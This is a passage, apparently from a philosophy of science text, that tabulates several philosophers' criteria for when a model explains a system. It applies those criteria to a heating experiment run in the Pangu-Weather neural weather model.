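| Craver | A match between the model's variables and the parts of the system, and between their relations and real causal relations |
| Strevens | Evidence that the model includes the factors that make a difference and is false only about those that don't |
| Bokulich | Correct answers about how the outcome would change under other conditions, even if the model includes fictions |
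| Sullivan | Evidence from outside the model that the features it relies on matter in the real system |
| Chirimuuta | Scientists' ability to foresee the model's typical results without calculating them |
| Crook and Kästner | Better predictions, answers and control of the system after scientists have analysed the model and combined it with other evidence |
| Beisbart | An explanation that scientists have identified in the model, have good reason to accept and can use |

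They would therefore disagree about the experiment in which Hakim and Masanam heated the tropics in Pangu-Weather and the resulting waves spread as theory predicts. Friedman would have been satisfied by good forecasts alone. Bokulich would take the experiment as evidence that the network captures how the atmosphere depends on heating. Sullivan could point to the established theory of such waves as part of the link between the network and the atmosphere. Beisbart would object that the explanation comes from that theory and that nobody has found it in the network. Craver would also ask whether the network's internal activity corresponds to the movements of air that carry the waves.
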